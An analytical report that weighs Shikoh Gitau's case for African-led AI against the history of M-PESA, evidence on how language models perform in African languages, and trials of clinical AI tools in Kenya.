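# Shikoh Gitau's case for African-led AI

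## What Gitau argues, and why she starts from mobile money

Shikoh Gitau is a Kenyan computer scientist and the chief executive of Qhala, a digital innovation company in Nairobi. She argues that Africans should build artificial intelligence around their own languages, data and needs, rather than only consume systems designed elsewhere. In this report, "African-led AI" means AI for which people in Africa decide the aims, data and design, even if some components come from elsewhere. An "imported system" is a model or product that an organisation outside Africa designs and controls, and that people in Africa use with little modification. Gitau's main precedent is M-PESA, the service through which Kenyans have sent each other money by mobile phone since 2007.

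### From Khayelitsha to Qhala

In her early research, Gitau studied what happens when people who have never used a computer try to go online with a phone. As a doctoral student at the University of Cape Town, she spent 13 weeks teaching eight seamstresses in Khayelitsha, a poor township outside the city, to use the internet on phones they already owned. *After Access* (Gitau, Marsden and Donner, 2010) describes six obstacles the women faced, none of them coverage or price. Operators' set-up menus required users to know their phone's make and model. Every mobile website the women found was in English. Gmail's sign-up page told phone users to go to the site "on your computer". One woman could not get an email address because her phone did not display an image she had to read, and the error message directed her to a desktop computer, which she did not have.

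The paper attributes these users' difficulties to designers' assumption that everyone owned a PC, or had at least used one, and doesn't accuse any company of shutting them out. A badly configured phone is a nuisance for someone with a computer at work, but it can keep someone who has only the phone from ever getting online. With eight participants, the study can't show how common the problem was, but it does show how an assumption that is harmless in one country becomes a barrier in another.

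The same paper described a possible service that would ask job seekers a series of questions and assemble a CV from the answers. *Designing Ummeli* (2013), Gitau's doctoral thesis, describes how she and job seekers in Khayelitsha built it, along with tools for finding and recommending work. By the time she graduated, a South African foundation was extending the service nationally, free of charge, according to UCT News' *How Gitau got to Google* (2013).

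Gitau recounts her career in CIO Africa's *Becoming Dr Shikoh Gitau*. She was a research assistant at Microsoft from 2008 to 2010, then spent three years at Google studying users in emerging markets. From 2015 to 2017 she advised governments on digital services at the African Development Bank. She then joined Safaricom, Kenya's largest mobile operator, and led its innovation hub, Alpha, until January 2020. Qhala came after Alpha closed. She is also a nonresident scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, according to its profile *Shikoh Gitau*. Her time at Safaricom gave her inside knowledge of the company that runs M-PESA, but the service was already ten years old when she joined.

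### The steps of the argument

Gitau begins with Africa's need for AI. She told a podcast host that people elsewhere talk about AI as something nice to have, but "for us, it's a matter of life and death," The American Bazaar reported. Her main example is the shortage of doctors. Data2X's *Rethinking AI, Why Africa is Poised to Lead the Next Wave* (2026), a summary of another interview, similarly contrasts using AI to draft emails in rich countries with using it to meet urgent needs in African ones.

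An urgent need does not by itself favour building locally, because a good imported system that works today beats a local one that arrives in five years. The case for African-led AI therefore rests on Gitau's next claim, that imported systems carry other people's assumptions. Data2X reports her view that many AI systems treat knowledge and problem-solving as individual matters, while many African societies treat them as shared, and that these systems handle even a widely spoken language such as Swahili poorly. The Khayelitsha study is a small, well-documented example of the same kind of failure, but it also supports a reply to her, which is that foreign companies can fix such faults once somebody points them out. The study calls none of the obstacles technically insurmountable, and notes that Nokia and Microsoft had already begun to offer email addresses that people could create from a phone.

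Gitau argues that the people who live with a problem are best placed to define it. *Building Global Tech Solutions from Kenya* (Jahangeer and Gitau, 2026) discusses her preference for technology that starts from real-world problems. At a United Nations meeting in 2025, she applied the point to policy, asking who drafts Africa's AI rules and whether they have Africa at heart. She said there that Africa can win the AI race "because we're defining what the race is about", according to the imperfect captions in the Internet Governance Forum's *AI Readiness in Africa in a Shifting Geopolitical Landscape* (2025).

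Being African is only a rough guide to how close someone is to a problem. A developer in Nairobi may know as little about a farmer in Chad as a developer in London does. Gitau is Kenyan, and she trained the women in Khayelitsha through an interpreter. The weeks she spent with them seem to have mattered more than her being African.

Gitau concludes that Africans need the capability to build. In *Why Hasty AI Regulation Could Hurt Africa*, Gitau and Kitonga (2024) divide that capability into data, digital infrastructure, talent and markets. In her CIO Africa account, Gitau proposes a bargain to obtain it. AI companies need African data to make their products inclusive, so she argues that Africans should ask for computing power on the continent and training for young people in return.

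Technology sovereignty is the idea that connects these points. Gitau uses the term to mean the ability to define one's own context and future instead of having others define them. This is a looser standard than owning every machine and model. A country could meet it with rented servers if its own people decide what the servers are for.

### What "African-led" can mean

People use the phrase for at least three different things, and they differ greatly in cost.

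The least demanding form of African-led AI is **using foreign tools for local ends**. Gitau clearly accepts this, since she credits Facebook, WhatsApp and cloud services with helping Africans. In December 2026 the OpenAI Foundation chose Qhala's nonprofit arm to host an AI engineer as a full-time employee for two years. Wakoba (2026), in *Qhala Selected for OpenAI Foundation’s $100 Million AI Initiative*, reports that the engineer will receive credits for OpenAI's models and mentoring from its staff, while host organisations may pick models from any provider. Gitau said the fellowship would help build "African-led solutions", so she evidently does not think American money and models disqualify a project.

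**Adapting foreign models** requires more, because somebody must collect local data and know how to train an existing model further on it. Gitau's writing supports this approach too. She and Kitonga say that custom AI applications perform best when developers train them on data from the setting where people will use them, and they want governments to pay for much of that data.

**Training and owning models** is the most demanding meaning, and Gitau's words support it least directly. Some support comes from her request for computing power on the continent and her co-written complaint that African researchers must rent it at prices that can be exorbitant. But the argument from need, assumptions and closeness requires only that Africans be able to change or refuse a model that does not fit, not that an African company train a large one from scratch. It is harder to say whether they can do that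 without owning a model, though M-PESA helps answer part of that question.

### How M-PESA works, and who made it

Gitau treats M-PESA as the model case of leapfrogging, which means skipping a stage of technology that richer countries went through, in this case the bank branch. The transcript of her 2024 interview on the podcast *Amplifying Cognition* wrongly dates the service to 1997. Safaricom launched it in March 2007.

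A customer can register with Safaricom without a bank account. She hands cash to an agent, typically a shop that already sells phone credit. The agent has bought a stock of electronic money in advance, called the float, and transfers the same value into her account. To pay someone, she chooses an instruction from a menu on her SIM card, and the phone sends it as a text message. The recipient can then collect cash from another agent. A pooled bank account holds all the real money, and its balance must always match the electronic money in circulation. Hughes and Lonie (2007), in *M-PESA*, describe a shopkeeper who paid 7,000 shillings (about $100) to a supplier nearly 100 miles away for a fee of less than a dollar.

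Nick Hughes and Susie Lonie ran the project for Vodafone, the British telecoms group to which Safaricom belonged. By their account, Hughes developed the proposal in 2003, after a conversation with an official from Britain's Department for International Development (DFID), which had a fund for financial services in poor countries. Hughes writes that a project with low expected returns would have lost to others competing for capital inside Vodafone, and the grant avoided that problem. DFID's *Talking technology with my mum* (2013) puts the British government's contribution at £910,000 and Vodafone's at £990,000. The fund's rules allowed a company to contribute its share in staff time.

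Sources disagree about who wrote the software. Hughes and Lonie name Sagentia, a British firm, as does UKCDR's *Supporting Technological Innovation to Improve Financial Inclusion*. The Alliance for Financial Inclusion's *Enabling mobile money transfer* (2010) credits Consult Hyperion, an information technology consultancy that also audited the system. Hughes and Lonie are the better source because they managed the project. At launch, Safaricom operated the service in Kenya, while Vodafone owned, hosted and developed it.

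This complicates the claim that M-PESA is a purely African invention, but the managers' account also strongly supports Gitau's argument. Lonie writes that "sitting in a comfortable office in England and deciding what Africa needs" is bound to fail. The team looked for ready-made software but found that every platform was designed around Western banking, so they built their own. They also misjudged what people would use it for. The pilot, which began in October 2005 with eight agent shops and nearly 500 customers, was designed for repaying small loans, but customers soon found other uses. Traders paid each other, larger businesses stored takings overnight, and travellers deposited cash before a journey and withdrew it on arrival. Some customers sent phone credit to relatives in the countryside.

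The lender in the pilot, Faulu Kenya, struggled to fit the system to its paper records. A simpler offer, sending money home, was then chosen for the national launch at a workshop with Safaricom's commercial staff. Kenyan users and managers thus found the use for a platform built with British money and engineering.

### A regulator without a rulebook

M-PESA held the public's money but was not a bank, and Kenya had no law for such a service. The Alliance for Financial Inclusion study describes how the central bank dealt with this. Central bank staff helped produce the study, so its account of them is probably favorable.

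Safaricom approached the central bank in August 2006. In January 2007 the bank's lawyers concluded that M-PESA did not take deposits as the Banking Act defined them. Customers kept control of their money at all times, Safaricom could not lend or spend it, and nobody earned interest on it. The money was held in a trust account at a commercial bank, so Safaricom's own business could not put it at risk. Consult Hyperion tested the system's security. In February 2007 the central bank issued a letter of no objection, on condition that Safaricom protect against fraud and loss, take measures against money laundering, keep proper records and comply with existing law. Safaricom also had to send monthly figures.

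M-PESA's success brought opposition. By the end of 2008 it had more customers than all of Kenya's banks combined, the banks were complaining of unequal treatment, and the finance minister had publicly demanded an audit. The central bank responded with evidence it had gathered, including a survey of more than 3,000 users in which over 80 percent were happy with the service, and M-PESA stayed in operation.

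Gitau argues that African governments should likewise let an AI industry grow before they write strict rules for it. Mobile money did have some oversight, though. The central bank had no specific law for it, but it spent months asking questions before launch and was clear that it wanted to keep customers from losing their savings.

### What changed for Kenyans

Gitau has said that 2 percent of Kenyans had financial services before M-PESA and that 98 percent have them now. Kenya's FinAccess household surveys also show a large rise, but from a higher starting point and to a lower level. In 2006, before M-PESA, about 27 percent of respondents had formal access, according to the survey results reproduced by the Alliance for Financial Inclusion. That total includes 19 percent who used a bank, a building society or the Postbank and 8 percent who used savings cooperatives or microfinance lenders.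 Another 35 percent had only informal savings groups, and 38 percent had nothing. Ndung’u, the central bank's governor in those years, gives 26.7 percent for 2006 and over 75 percent for 2016. The 2024 FinAccess survey found that 84.8 percent had formal access and about one Kenyan adult in ten had no access of any kind.

A rise from 27 to 85 percent is remarkable even without the exaggeration. M-PESA was not responsible for all of it, since retail banks such as Equity were growing quickly before the launch. But mobile money spread very fast. *Enabling Mobile Money Policies in Kenya* (Di Castri, Gidvani and Muthiora, 2014) reports that, in March 2014, 12.5 million customers had used it within the previous 30 days.

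In 2016, the economists Tavneet Suri and William Jack published *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money*, the best-known attempt to measure whether access to mobile money makes people better off. They followed Kenyan households between 2008 and 2014 and compared those that gained many M-PESA agents nearby in the early years with those that gained few. The households that gained more agents later consumed more per person. From this, Suri and Jack estimated that M-PESA had lifted 194,000 households, or 2 percent of the Kenyan total, out of poverty, with larger effects in households headed by women. Their method works only if agents did not choose places that were about to prosper anyway.

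Milford Bateman, Maren Duvendack and Nicholas Loubere challenged the study in the *Review of African Political Economy* in 2019. They argued that it neglected the small businesses that fail or push out others, the growth of personal debt, and the profits that flow to foreign shareholders. The first two objections concern whether the estimate is too high. The third does not affect the estimate, but it matters for Gitau's case because a service can help its users while much of the profit goes abroad. A gain for 2 percent of households is also much more modest than the transformation often attributed to M-PESA.

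### Where the comparison with AI breaks

M-PESA shows that a project can depend on foreign money, ownership and code and still succeed because people in Kenya shaped it. That is good evidence for the less demanding meanings of "African-led", but much weaker evidence for meanings that involve training and owning models.

Cost is one reason. M-PESA ran on text messages and basic phones, and the existing phone network provided most of its infrastructure. Hughes called it a new application of existing technology. The British grant and Vodafone's matching share came to £1.9 million. Training a large AI model, by contrast, requires a lot of specialised hardware, and Gitau and Kitonga observe that none of the world's 500 most powerful commercially available computers was in sub-Saharan Africa. Ndemo and Ragnet (2025), in *AI sovereignty in Kenya*, list infrastructure, governance, data ownership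 and human capital as conditions for the country's AI sovereignty.

Control also differs. Vodafone owned the platform, but Safaricom had the network, the customers and the relationship with the agents, so neither could easily do without the other. An African start-up that rents a model from an American company has no such leverage over its supplier. Lacina Koné, who heads the intergovernmental body Smart Africa, told the Internet Governance Forum session that over 1,000 African start-ups were building on models located outside the continent.

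Local conditions also mattered, and they were unusual even for mobile money. Omwansa attributes much of M-PESA's success to the state of Kenya's phone and banking markets. A rival operator, Zain, launched a similar service in Kenya in the same year and failed. The leapfrogging was also only partial. Customers bypassed bank branches, but a commercial bank held the money, and agents in remote areas went to branches for cash.

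Finally, a money transfer is easy to check. The recipient can see whether the shillings arrived, and a regulator can compare the electronic total with the bank balance. An AI system's medical advice or translation can be wrong without anyone noticing, so light supervision is riskier for AI than for mobile money.

Mobile money and AI meet directly in lending. Gitau pointed out in the American Bazaar report that a Kenyan's behaviour on the phone now determines how much she can borrow. Lenders can set limits this way because years of mobile payments have left a record of how people without bank accounts earn and spend, which no model developer abroad could have produced alone. That record gives some support to Gitau's claim that African data is something to bargain with, though a Kenyan borrower gains from the bargain only if she has a say in how lenders use the data.

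## African languages and the charge of bias

Gitau's claim that imported systems carry other people's assumptions is easiest to test on language, because researchers can ask a model the same question in English and Swahili and compare the answers. Her complaint extends beyond wrong answers. Data2X paraphrases her as saying that models miss context, idiom and tone in Swahili, and she wants AI to reflect knowledge spread across families and communities as well as what individuals know. She has also written with her colleague Kavengi Kitonga about the erasure of Black people, starting from an embarrassing incident at Google.

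### Gemini's pictures

In February 2024, users of Google's Gemini chatbot found that it drew America's founding fathers and Nazi soldiers only as people of colour. Within two days Google had stopped it from making any pictures of people. McNally writes in *AI So White... and why the Gemini ‘white racism’ saga was overblown* that AI companies try to counteract stereotypes by rewording users' requests without telling them, and that Google had overcompensated.

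Gitau and Kitonga opened their article against hasty regulation with this episode. They wrote that it looked like "poetic justice", particularly to Black people, because others had now experienced some of the erasure that had so often targeted Black people's history and existence.

The episode is weak evidence that AI erases Africans, since Gemini erred in the opposite direction. The stereotypes that Google was trying to correct are better evidence. The year before, McNally had asked image generators for pictures of Ethiopian classrooms, and they kept drawing a white teacher in charge of students of colour, who often sat on the floor. No company suspended a product over those images. McNally doesn't say how many pictures the tools made, and tools from 2023 are a poor guide to current ones. Chair (2026) gives a more recent anecdote in *Linguistic Diversity*. Chenai Chair, who leads the Masakhane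 African Languages Hub, was using a generative AI tool that offered her a name because it sounded African. When she asked which language it came from, she learned that it was just a bunch of syllables.

### Why a model does worse in Wolof than in English

A language model learns by predicting text, so it learns most about the languages that people write most online. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) examined FineWeb2, a large collection of web pages in languages other than English. Russian accounts for 13 percent of its documents and all African languages together for less than half a percent. The amount of web text also varies widely among African languages. *AfroBench* (Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates of 2.4 gigabytes in Swahili and 5 megabytes in Wolof, a major language of Senegal. Researchers call a language "low-resource"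 when it has little digital text or speech for training AI.

Government policy helps explain the shortage. Nigeria's official language is English, and only three of its 512 indigenous languages have regional recognition, according to *Where Are We?* (Adebara, Toyin and colleagues, 2025). Newspapers and government documents across the continent therefore appear mostly in English, French or Portuguese. Even the African Union publishes its documents in English and French, although Swahili is one of its official languages.

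The next problem is cost. Models process text in fragments called tokens, and companies charge by the token. A common English word is usually one token, while words from languages that were rare in the training text break into several. Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, found that GPT-5 uses 1.22 tokens per word in English, 1.87 in Swahili and 8.97 in Amharic, which has its own script.

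Suppose a customer sends a bank's chatbot 1,000 words and gets 1,000 words back. In English, that is 1,220 tokens each way. At the prices Somide uses, $2.50 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, the exchange costs about 1.5 cents. It costs about 2.3 cents in Swahili and 11 cents in Amharic. For a million such exchanges a month, the bank would pay about $183,000 a year in English, $281,000 in Swahili and $1.35 million in Amharic. These figures probably overstate the extra cost of Amharic, because one Amharic word often expresses what takes several words in English.

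Somide checked whether languages that break into more tokens also get worse answers, using the scores of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on tests of knowledge, logic and mathematics.

| Language | Tokens per word (GPT-5) | Cost relative to English | Average score (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 1.87 | 1.54 | 74.4 |
| Hausa | 1.64 | 1.35 | 69.1 |
| Yoruba | 2.26 | 1.85 | 63.6 |
| Amharic | 8.97 | 7.36 | 59.3 |
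| Wolof | 1.85 | 1.52 | 37.0 |

Across 15 languages, there was almost no correlation between processing cost and accuracy. Wolof is cheap to process, but GPT-4o did badly in it, which Somide attributes to the lack of Wolof text in training. So splitting words makes a service slower and more expensive, and a shortage of training text makes it less accurate.

Idiom and tone depend more on a later stage of training, when developers adjust a model using people's ratings of its answers. If few of those raters speak Wolof, the model can give an answer that is grammatical but rude, or translate a proverb word for word, without anyone giving it a low rating.

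Developers may also fail to notice, because many of their tests are translations from English. A translated exam measures whether a model can answer an English speaker's question in Yoruba, but it is a poor test of whether the model understands a Yoruba joke. The translations can also be faulty. Azime and colleagues attribute some of Yoruba's low scores to known errors in a widely used set of translated sentences. Tests for other languages are still to come. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026) is a plan for testing models on Oshindonga and Oshikwanyama, two varieties of Namibia's Oshiwambo. Oshiwambo is not among the languages listed for NLLB-200 and MADLAD-400, two of the best-known multilingual translation models.

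### Data sets and data systems

More text would not solve every problem Gitau raises. Qubit Hub, the AI research lab that Qhala incubated, distinguishes a data set from a "data system", by which it means the history, context and use that give the data their meaning. Gitau's example is directions that people give using named trees and bridges. Software could transcribe such directions perfectly and still not get anyone to the right house, because the transcript doesn't record where those trees and bridges are.

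This is a better argument for local involvement than the shortage of text. A company abroad can buy recordings, but it has to ask someone who lives nearby where the tree is. The distinction also makes data collection harder, because someone must note who was speaking, where and why, and update the record when the tree comes down.

### What the benchmarks found

AfroBench is a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions for comparing AI models. It covers 64 African languages and 15 tasks, from labelling parts of speech to solving mathematical problems. Ojo and colleagues also made a shorter version, with seven tasks in 14 African languages and English. On that version, GPT-4o scored 85.1 in English and averaged 66.0 in the African languages. Google's Gemma 2, the best of the models that anyone can download, scored 80.6 in English, close to GPT-4o, but averaged only 43.5 in the African languages.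 Of those languages, the models did best in Swahili and worst in Wolof.

*IrokoBench* tests models in 17 languages on judging whether one sentence follows from another, solving math problems and answering multiple-choice questions. It uses human translators instead of machine translation. The Decoder reported the results under the headline *IrokoBench uncovers a 45% performance gap between English and African languages*.

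Adebara and colleagues built the broadest of these benchmarks, Sahara, which covers 517 languages. Only one task, identifying the language of a text, includes them all, and no other covers more than 29. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first with an overall score of 38.85, ahead of GPT-4o with 36.94. These scores average percentages of correct answers with translation scores that rarely come near 100, so a score below 50 doesn't mean a model got most questions wrong. On the language identification task, GPT-4o was right about one time in five.

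These scores are from 2024 models, and later models have improved unevenly. Azime and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 averaged 67.0 in African languages on the short AfroBench, one point more than GPT-4o. Its gap with English was 14 points, down from GPT-4o's 19, but mostly because it scored lower in English. The downloadable models gained more, which matters for African developers who want to run a model on their own machines. Gemma 3 averaged 52.6, nine points above the Gemma 2 model of the same size.

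The results for Swahili alone look much better. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives each Claude model's score on a professionally translated exam as a percentage of its English score. Claude Opus 4.1, from 2025, reached 89.8 percent in Swahili and 80.3 percent in Yoruba. The weakest model in an earlier version of Anthropic's table reached 64.7 percent in Swahili and 46.1 percent in Yoruba. OpenAI's GPT-5-thinking did slightly better than the earlier o3 in both languages, according to Slator's *ChatGPT5 Multilingual Performance*.

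Anthropic tests its newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2, on a version of the exam that covers 42 languages from around the world, while Africa alone has more than 2,000. Specialist African testing also lags behind the technology. The report by Azime and colleagues came out in October 2026, but the OpenAI and Google models it tested were already well out of date, so today's best models probably do better than those did.

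It is harder to say how much better they do in the smaller languages. Azime and colleagues found that GPT-4o replied reliably to prompts in Swahili but often failed or switched to English when prompted in Fon, Bambara, Tigrinya or Oromo. They then sorted 58 African languages by how ready they were for AI safety tests. Fifteen were "fully ready", among them Swahili, Hausa and Yoruba. Thirty-three were only "emerging", including Kikuyu and Luo, two major languages of Gitau's country. They put nearly all the remaining languages in the lowest category because those languages lack the standard test sentences.

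The gap with English is closing for a few large African languages, but hardly anyone is measuring it for most of the others. Swahili is a difficult example for Gitau's argument because it is the best served of the indigenous languages. If she means that models get facts wrong in Swahili, her complaint is becoming out of date. She may instead mean that they get idiom and tone wrong, and a multiple-choice exam can't show whether she is right about that.

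### Wrong answers and missing values

Gitau's point about communal thinking needs a different kind of evidence. Ubuntu is a southern African philosophy, summed up in the Zulu saying "a person is a person through other persons". In *African Data Ethics*, Barrett, Okolo and colleagues (2025) drew on 50 texts to work out what African thought implies for the use of data. Their principles include communal practices and a people's right to decide what happens to its data. They also complain that non-African writers on data ethics too rarely look beyond Ubuntu, and mention other traditions such as the Akan idea of personhood and the Ethiopian idea of "Medemer", or coming together. A developer therefore can't add "African values" to a model as if everyone on the continent agreed on them.

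Suppose a nurse in Nairobi asks a chatbot, in English, whether to pay her cousin's school fees or save for a house. If it tells her to put herself first, the answer contains no language or factual errors, and none of the benchmarks described above would count it as wrong. Training the chatbot on more Swahili might not change its advice. To test for this bias, researchers would have to compare a model's advice with what people in her community consider good advice, and those people may well disagree with one another.

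Barrett and colleagues show that African thinkers have developed communal ethics, but not that AI models ignore those ethics. *One Model, Many Personalities* (hilaryan, 2026) describes more relevant research, published by Anthropic in July 2026, in which Claude was warm and reassuring in Hindi, deferential to the user in Arabic, and more inclined to challenge assumptions in English and Russian. An American model evidently doesn't express the same attitudes in every language. But none of those languages is indigenous to sub-Saharan Africa, and being warm or deferential is different from thinking communally. Gitau's claim is plausible but still needs a direct test.

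### Local data, foreign models

The most direct remedy is to collect more data. In African Next Voices, universities and other organisations record speech for software that turns it into text. The Gates Foundation is the main funder, and Meta has also contributed. *African languages for AI* (Marivate, Adebara and Wanzare, 2025) lists 17 languages: five from the Kenyan team, including Kikuyu, Luo and Somali; five from the Nigerian team, including Hausa and Yoruba; and seven in South Africa, including Zulu. The teams pay speakers, ask for their consent and record both spontaneous conversation and reading aloud, on subjects such as health and farming. These methods preserve some of the context that Qubit Hub wants in a data system.

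Masakhane, a grassroots network of researchers, builds data sets and tests, and its members helped create AfroBench. Chair argues that small communities which digitised their own languages have gained a say in how others use them, but she has also met communities that refused. Younger people may want their language recorded while their elders say "absolutely not", and Chair admits she doesn't know who owns a language. She adds that governments could use such data to monitor what people say.

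The two main ways for developers to use the data are to build a new model or to fine-tune an existing one, which means training it further on new data. The South African company Lelapa AI built InkubaLM, a small model, specifically for African languages. *How Well Do Large Language Models Understand Your Home Language?* (Shikwambane, 2026) makes Lelapa's case for models that need few resources. Jacaranda Health, a maternal-health organisation in Kenya, took the cheaper route of fine-tuning Meta's Llama to make a Swahili version, UlizaLlama.

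Neither route guarantees a good general-purpose model. Jacaranda also made AfroLlama, which averaged 19.3 on the full AfroBench, while the Llama model it was based on scored 28.6. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Jacaranda adapted AfroLlama to only five African languages and the benchmark covers 64. Lugha-Llama, another model adapted for African languages, averaged 21.0 on the short version, compared with 67.0 for GPT-4.1. But it scored only 31.3 in English, so the format of the questions, as well as the languages, may have lowered its average.

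Small models do much better when developers train them for a single task. Ojo and colleagues found that, where suitable training data existed, these specialised models beat large general ones by about 11.5 points on average. The large models in that comparison are now old, but the result shows that good local data can make a model that is cheap to run much better.

Foreign companies are technically able to use the same data, and they can fix some of the problems themselves. Google gave Gemma 4 a larger token vocabulary, and Amharic now takes about 2.5 times as many tokens per word as English with Gemma 4, compared with more than seven times with GPT-5. The case for owning or adapting a model rests more on control. A foreign company can leave out a language with few paying customers, as the makers of the translation models left out Oshiwambo. The Namibian benchmark will include models that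 run on local hardware, partly to test whether Namibia could manage without a foreign supplier.

Publishing data openly also weakens Gitau's proposal to exchange data for computing power and training, because a company has little reason to trade for data it can download free. Publishing the recordings gets useful tools to speakers sooner, but it gives up some bargaining power unless the licence sets conditions on who may use the recordings and what they must provide in return.

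## Health care and the test of local need

Health care is Gitau's main example of why Africa needs AI. In the interview that The American Bazaar reported, she said there is one doctor for every 3,500 people. She has also said that Africa has 3,000 pathologists, the doctors who diagnose cancer and other diseases from tissue samples, for 1.5 billion people. That is one pathologist for every 500,000 people.

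Her figure for doctors is about right. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) cites 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa, or one for about every 3,300 people. The average in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, is 3.9 per 1,000. TechCabal's *AI will reshape African healthcare. Who controls it matters* (2026) gives a slightly worse figure for the whole continent, equivalent to one doctor for about every 3,800 people.

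The figure for pathologists is harder to check, but national estimates are similar. The University of Michigan's *Partnership powers AI-driven cancer diagnosis* cites estimates as low as 0.13 pathologists per 100,000 people in Kenya, or about one per 770,000. Okolue's *Researchers in Africa are using AI to fill the global health care gap* gives one per 500,000 for Nigeria and a world average of one per 25,000. None of these figures is an official count.

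Both of Gitau's figures leave out clinical officers, who treat most patients in Kenyan primary care. They hold a three-year diploma and often work without a senior colleague to consult. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that 60 percent of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries are among people who had already reached the health system. Many patients therefore get the wrong diagnosis or the wrong treatment.

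Gitau cites The Pathology Network, a start-up founded by the Kenyan pathologist Joshua Kibera, which works on the shortage of specialists. According to VC4A's *The Pathology Network*, a doctor orders a test online, and the company collects the sample, has it processed in a laboratory and passes it to a pathologist in its network, who writes the report. The Pathologist's *Pathology in Kenya* describes that network as global, so this Kenyan company may be bringing in foreign expertise. StartupList Africa's *The Pathology Network* records two investments of $50,000 each, in 2020 and 2022. The company doesn't appear to have published results on the speed or accuracy of its reports. The service VC4A describes relies on human pathologists, so it is a better example of local organisation than of AI.

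### When 80 percent is better than nothing

Gitau's boldest claim about health is that a patient could send a photo to an AI system and get a possible diagnosis, and that "even at 80% accuracy, it's better than no diagnosis at all". Whether she is right depends on how much harm a wrong diagnosis would do.

Suppose 1,000 people use such a system to check for a disease that 5 percent of them have. The system has 80 percent sensitivity, meaning it flags 80 percent of the people who are ill, and 80 percent specificity, meaning it clears 80 percent of the people who are well.

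| | Flagged as ill | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Well | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| Total | 230 | 770 | 1,000 |

The system is right about 800 people, as promised, but only 40 of the 230 people it flags are ill, or about 17 percent. A system that classified everyone as healthy would be right 95 percent of the time but miss everyone who was ill. The flags are much more reliable if the users are already likely to be ill. If half of the 1,000 people had the disease, 80 percent of those flagged would have it.

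Without the system, all 50 sick people would go undiagnosed. The system finds 40 of them but also raises 190 false alarms. Ignoring the ten people it wrongly reassures, it is worth using if the benefit of finding one sick person is more than 4.75 times the harm of one false alarm. A dangerous infection with a cheap, safe treatment could easily meet that standard. The balance is much worse if the treatment is toxic or costs a family its savings, or if the ten wrongly reassured people would otherwise have gone to a clinic.

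Follow-up also matters. If the disease is skin cancer, all 230 people need an examination and perhaps a biopsy, so the system would create more work for the specialists whose scarcity was the reason for using it. Gitau's claim holds best where a nurse can confirm the result with a quick test. It also assumes that the alternative is no diagnosis, but a patient at a Nairobi clinic would see a clinical officer. An AI tool there has to improve on what the officer would have done without it.

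### Exams for doctors and exams for models

Developers usually support medical claims for their models with exam scores. Qhala's *Beyond the Benchmark* argues that these scores can't establish that a model is safe for African clinics, because most of the tests assume Western diseases, health systems that operate in English, and data from distant journals and exams. Qhala points out that a doctor who moves to the United States, Britain or Australia must pass that country's own assessment. Developers, however, can introduce a model in Kenya with only an American exam score.

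Qhala cites a study that found that frontline health workers in Kenyan primary care use over 90 different clinical guidelines. A nurse treating a feverish child follows the health ministry's protocol and may be speaking Luo. The number of guidelines shows how much local material a useful test would have to include, but not how much Kenyan practice differs from American practice, since 90 guidelines could simply cover 90 conditions.

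*AfriMed-QA* (Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues, 2024) is already a large African alternative, with 15,275 questions and answers from 621 contributors in 16 countries. About 4,000 are multiple-choice exam questions, roughly 1,200 require short written answers, and 10,000 are questions a patient might ask. The team told contributors to use African sources and avoid American exam-preparation material.

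They tested 30 models on the experts' multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o scored highest, at 79 percent, while most small models, which a clinic could run on its own equipment, scored between 40 and 60 percent. Models specialised for medicine did worse than general models of similar size. GPT-4o scored about nine points lower on the experts' questions than on questions from the American licensing exam, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about six points lower.

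That gap is consistent with Qhala's argument, but African questions might just be harder. Yet the models did better on questions that mentioned African places than on the others, and Olatunji and colleagues couldn't explain why. Medical students and junior doctors wrote most of the questions that mentioned African places, so those may have been easier. Scores have since risen, and *QuarkMed Medical Foundation Model Technical Report* (2025) lists results of up to about 86 percent on the multiple-choice part.

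*Africa Health Check* (Nimo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) offers more direct evidence of bias. It found that models tended to default to Western treatments when asked about African settings, a bias that would not necessarily stop a model from passing an exam.

Qhala criticizes AfriMed-QA for being "Anglophone". Olatunji and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that over 60 percent of the expert multiple-choice questions came from West Africa. Other researchers have since built tests that are closer to daily practice. In Rwanda, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues built one from 5,609 questions contributed by community health workers, described in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*. Gitau co-wrote *Retrieval-Augmented Clinical Benchmarking for Contextual Model Testing in Kenyan Primary Care* (Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues, 2025), which sets out a method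 for testing models on Kenyan primary care.

Qhala's comparison with doctors could also include supervised work. Clinical officers in Kenya complete a year of it before they practise, because an exam can't show how well someone will treat real patients. The closest equivalent for a model is a trial in working clinics, and Nairobi has now had two.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health is a social enterprise that runs low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi. Its tool, AI Consult, checks clinical officers' notes while they see patients, but the officers make every decision. Whenever an officer finishes a section of the electronic record, the software sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o. A green tick means no concerns, a yellow bell marks advice, and a red pop-up warns of a serious problem. The officer must acknowledge the pop-up before continuing.

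Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, described one case in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026). She thought a four-month-old boy had a cold until a yellow alert from the tool prompted her to check his heart because his pulse was high. She heard a whoosh through the stethoscope, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Njeri finds the tool's advice helpful about half the time.

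The first study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each clinic. Then 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. Officers with AI Consult made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. The tool prevented one diagnostic error in about every 18 visits and one treatment error in about every 14.

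Patients in the AI group didn't clearly benefit. Eight days after their visit, 3.8 percent of them said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent in the other group. That difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60 percent of patients gave no answer.

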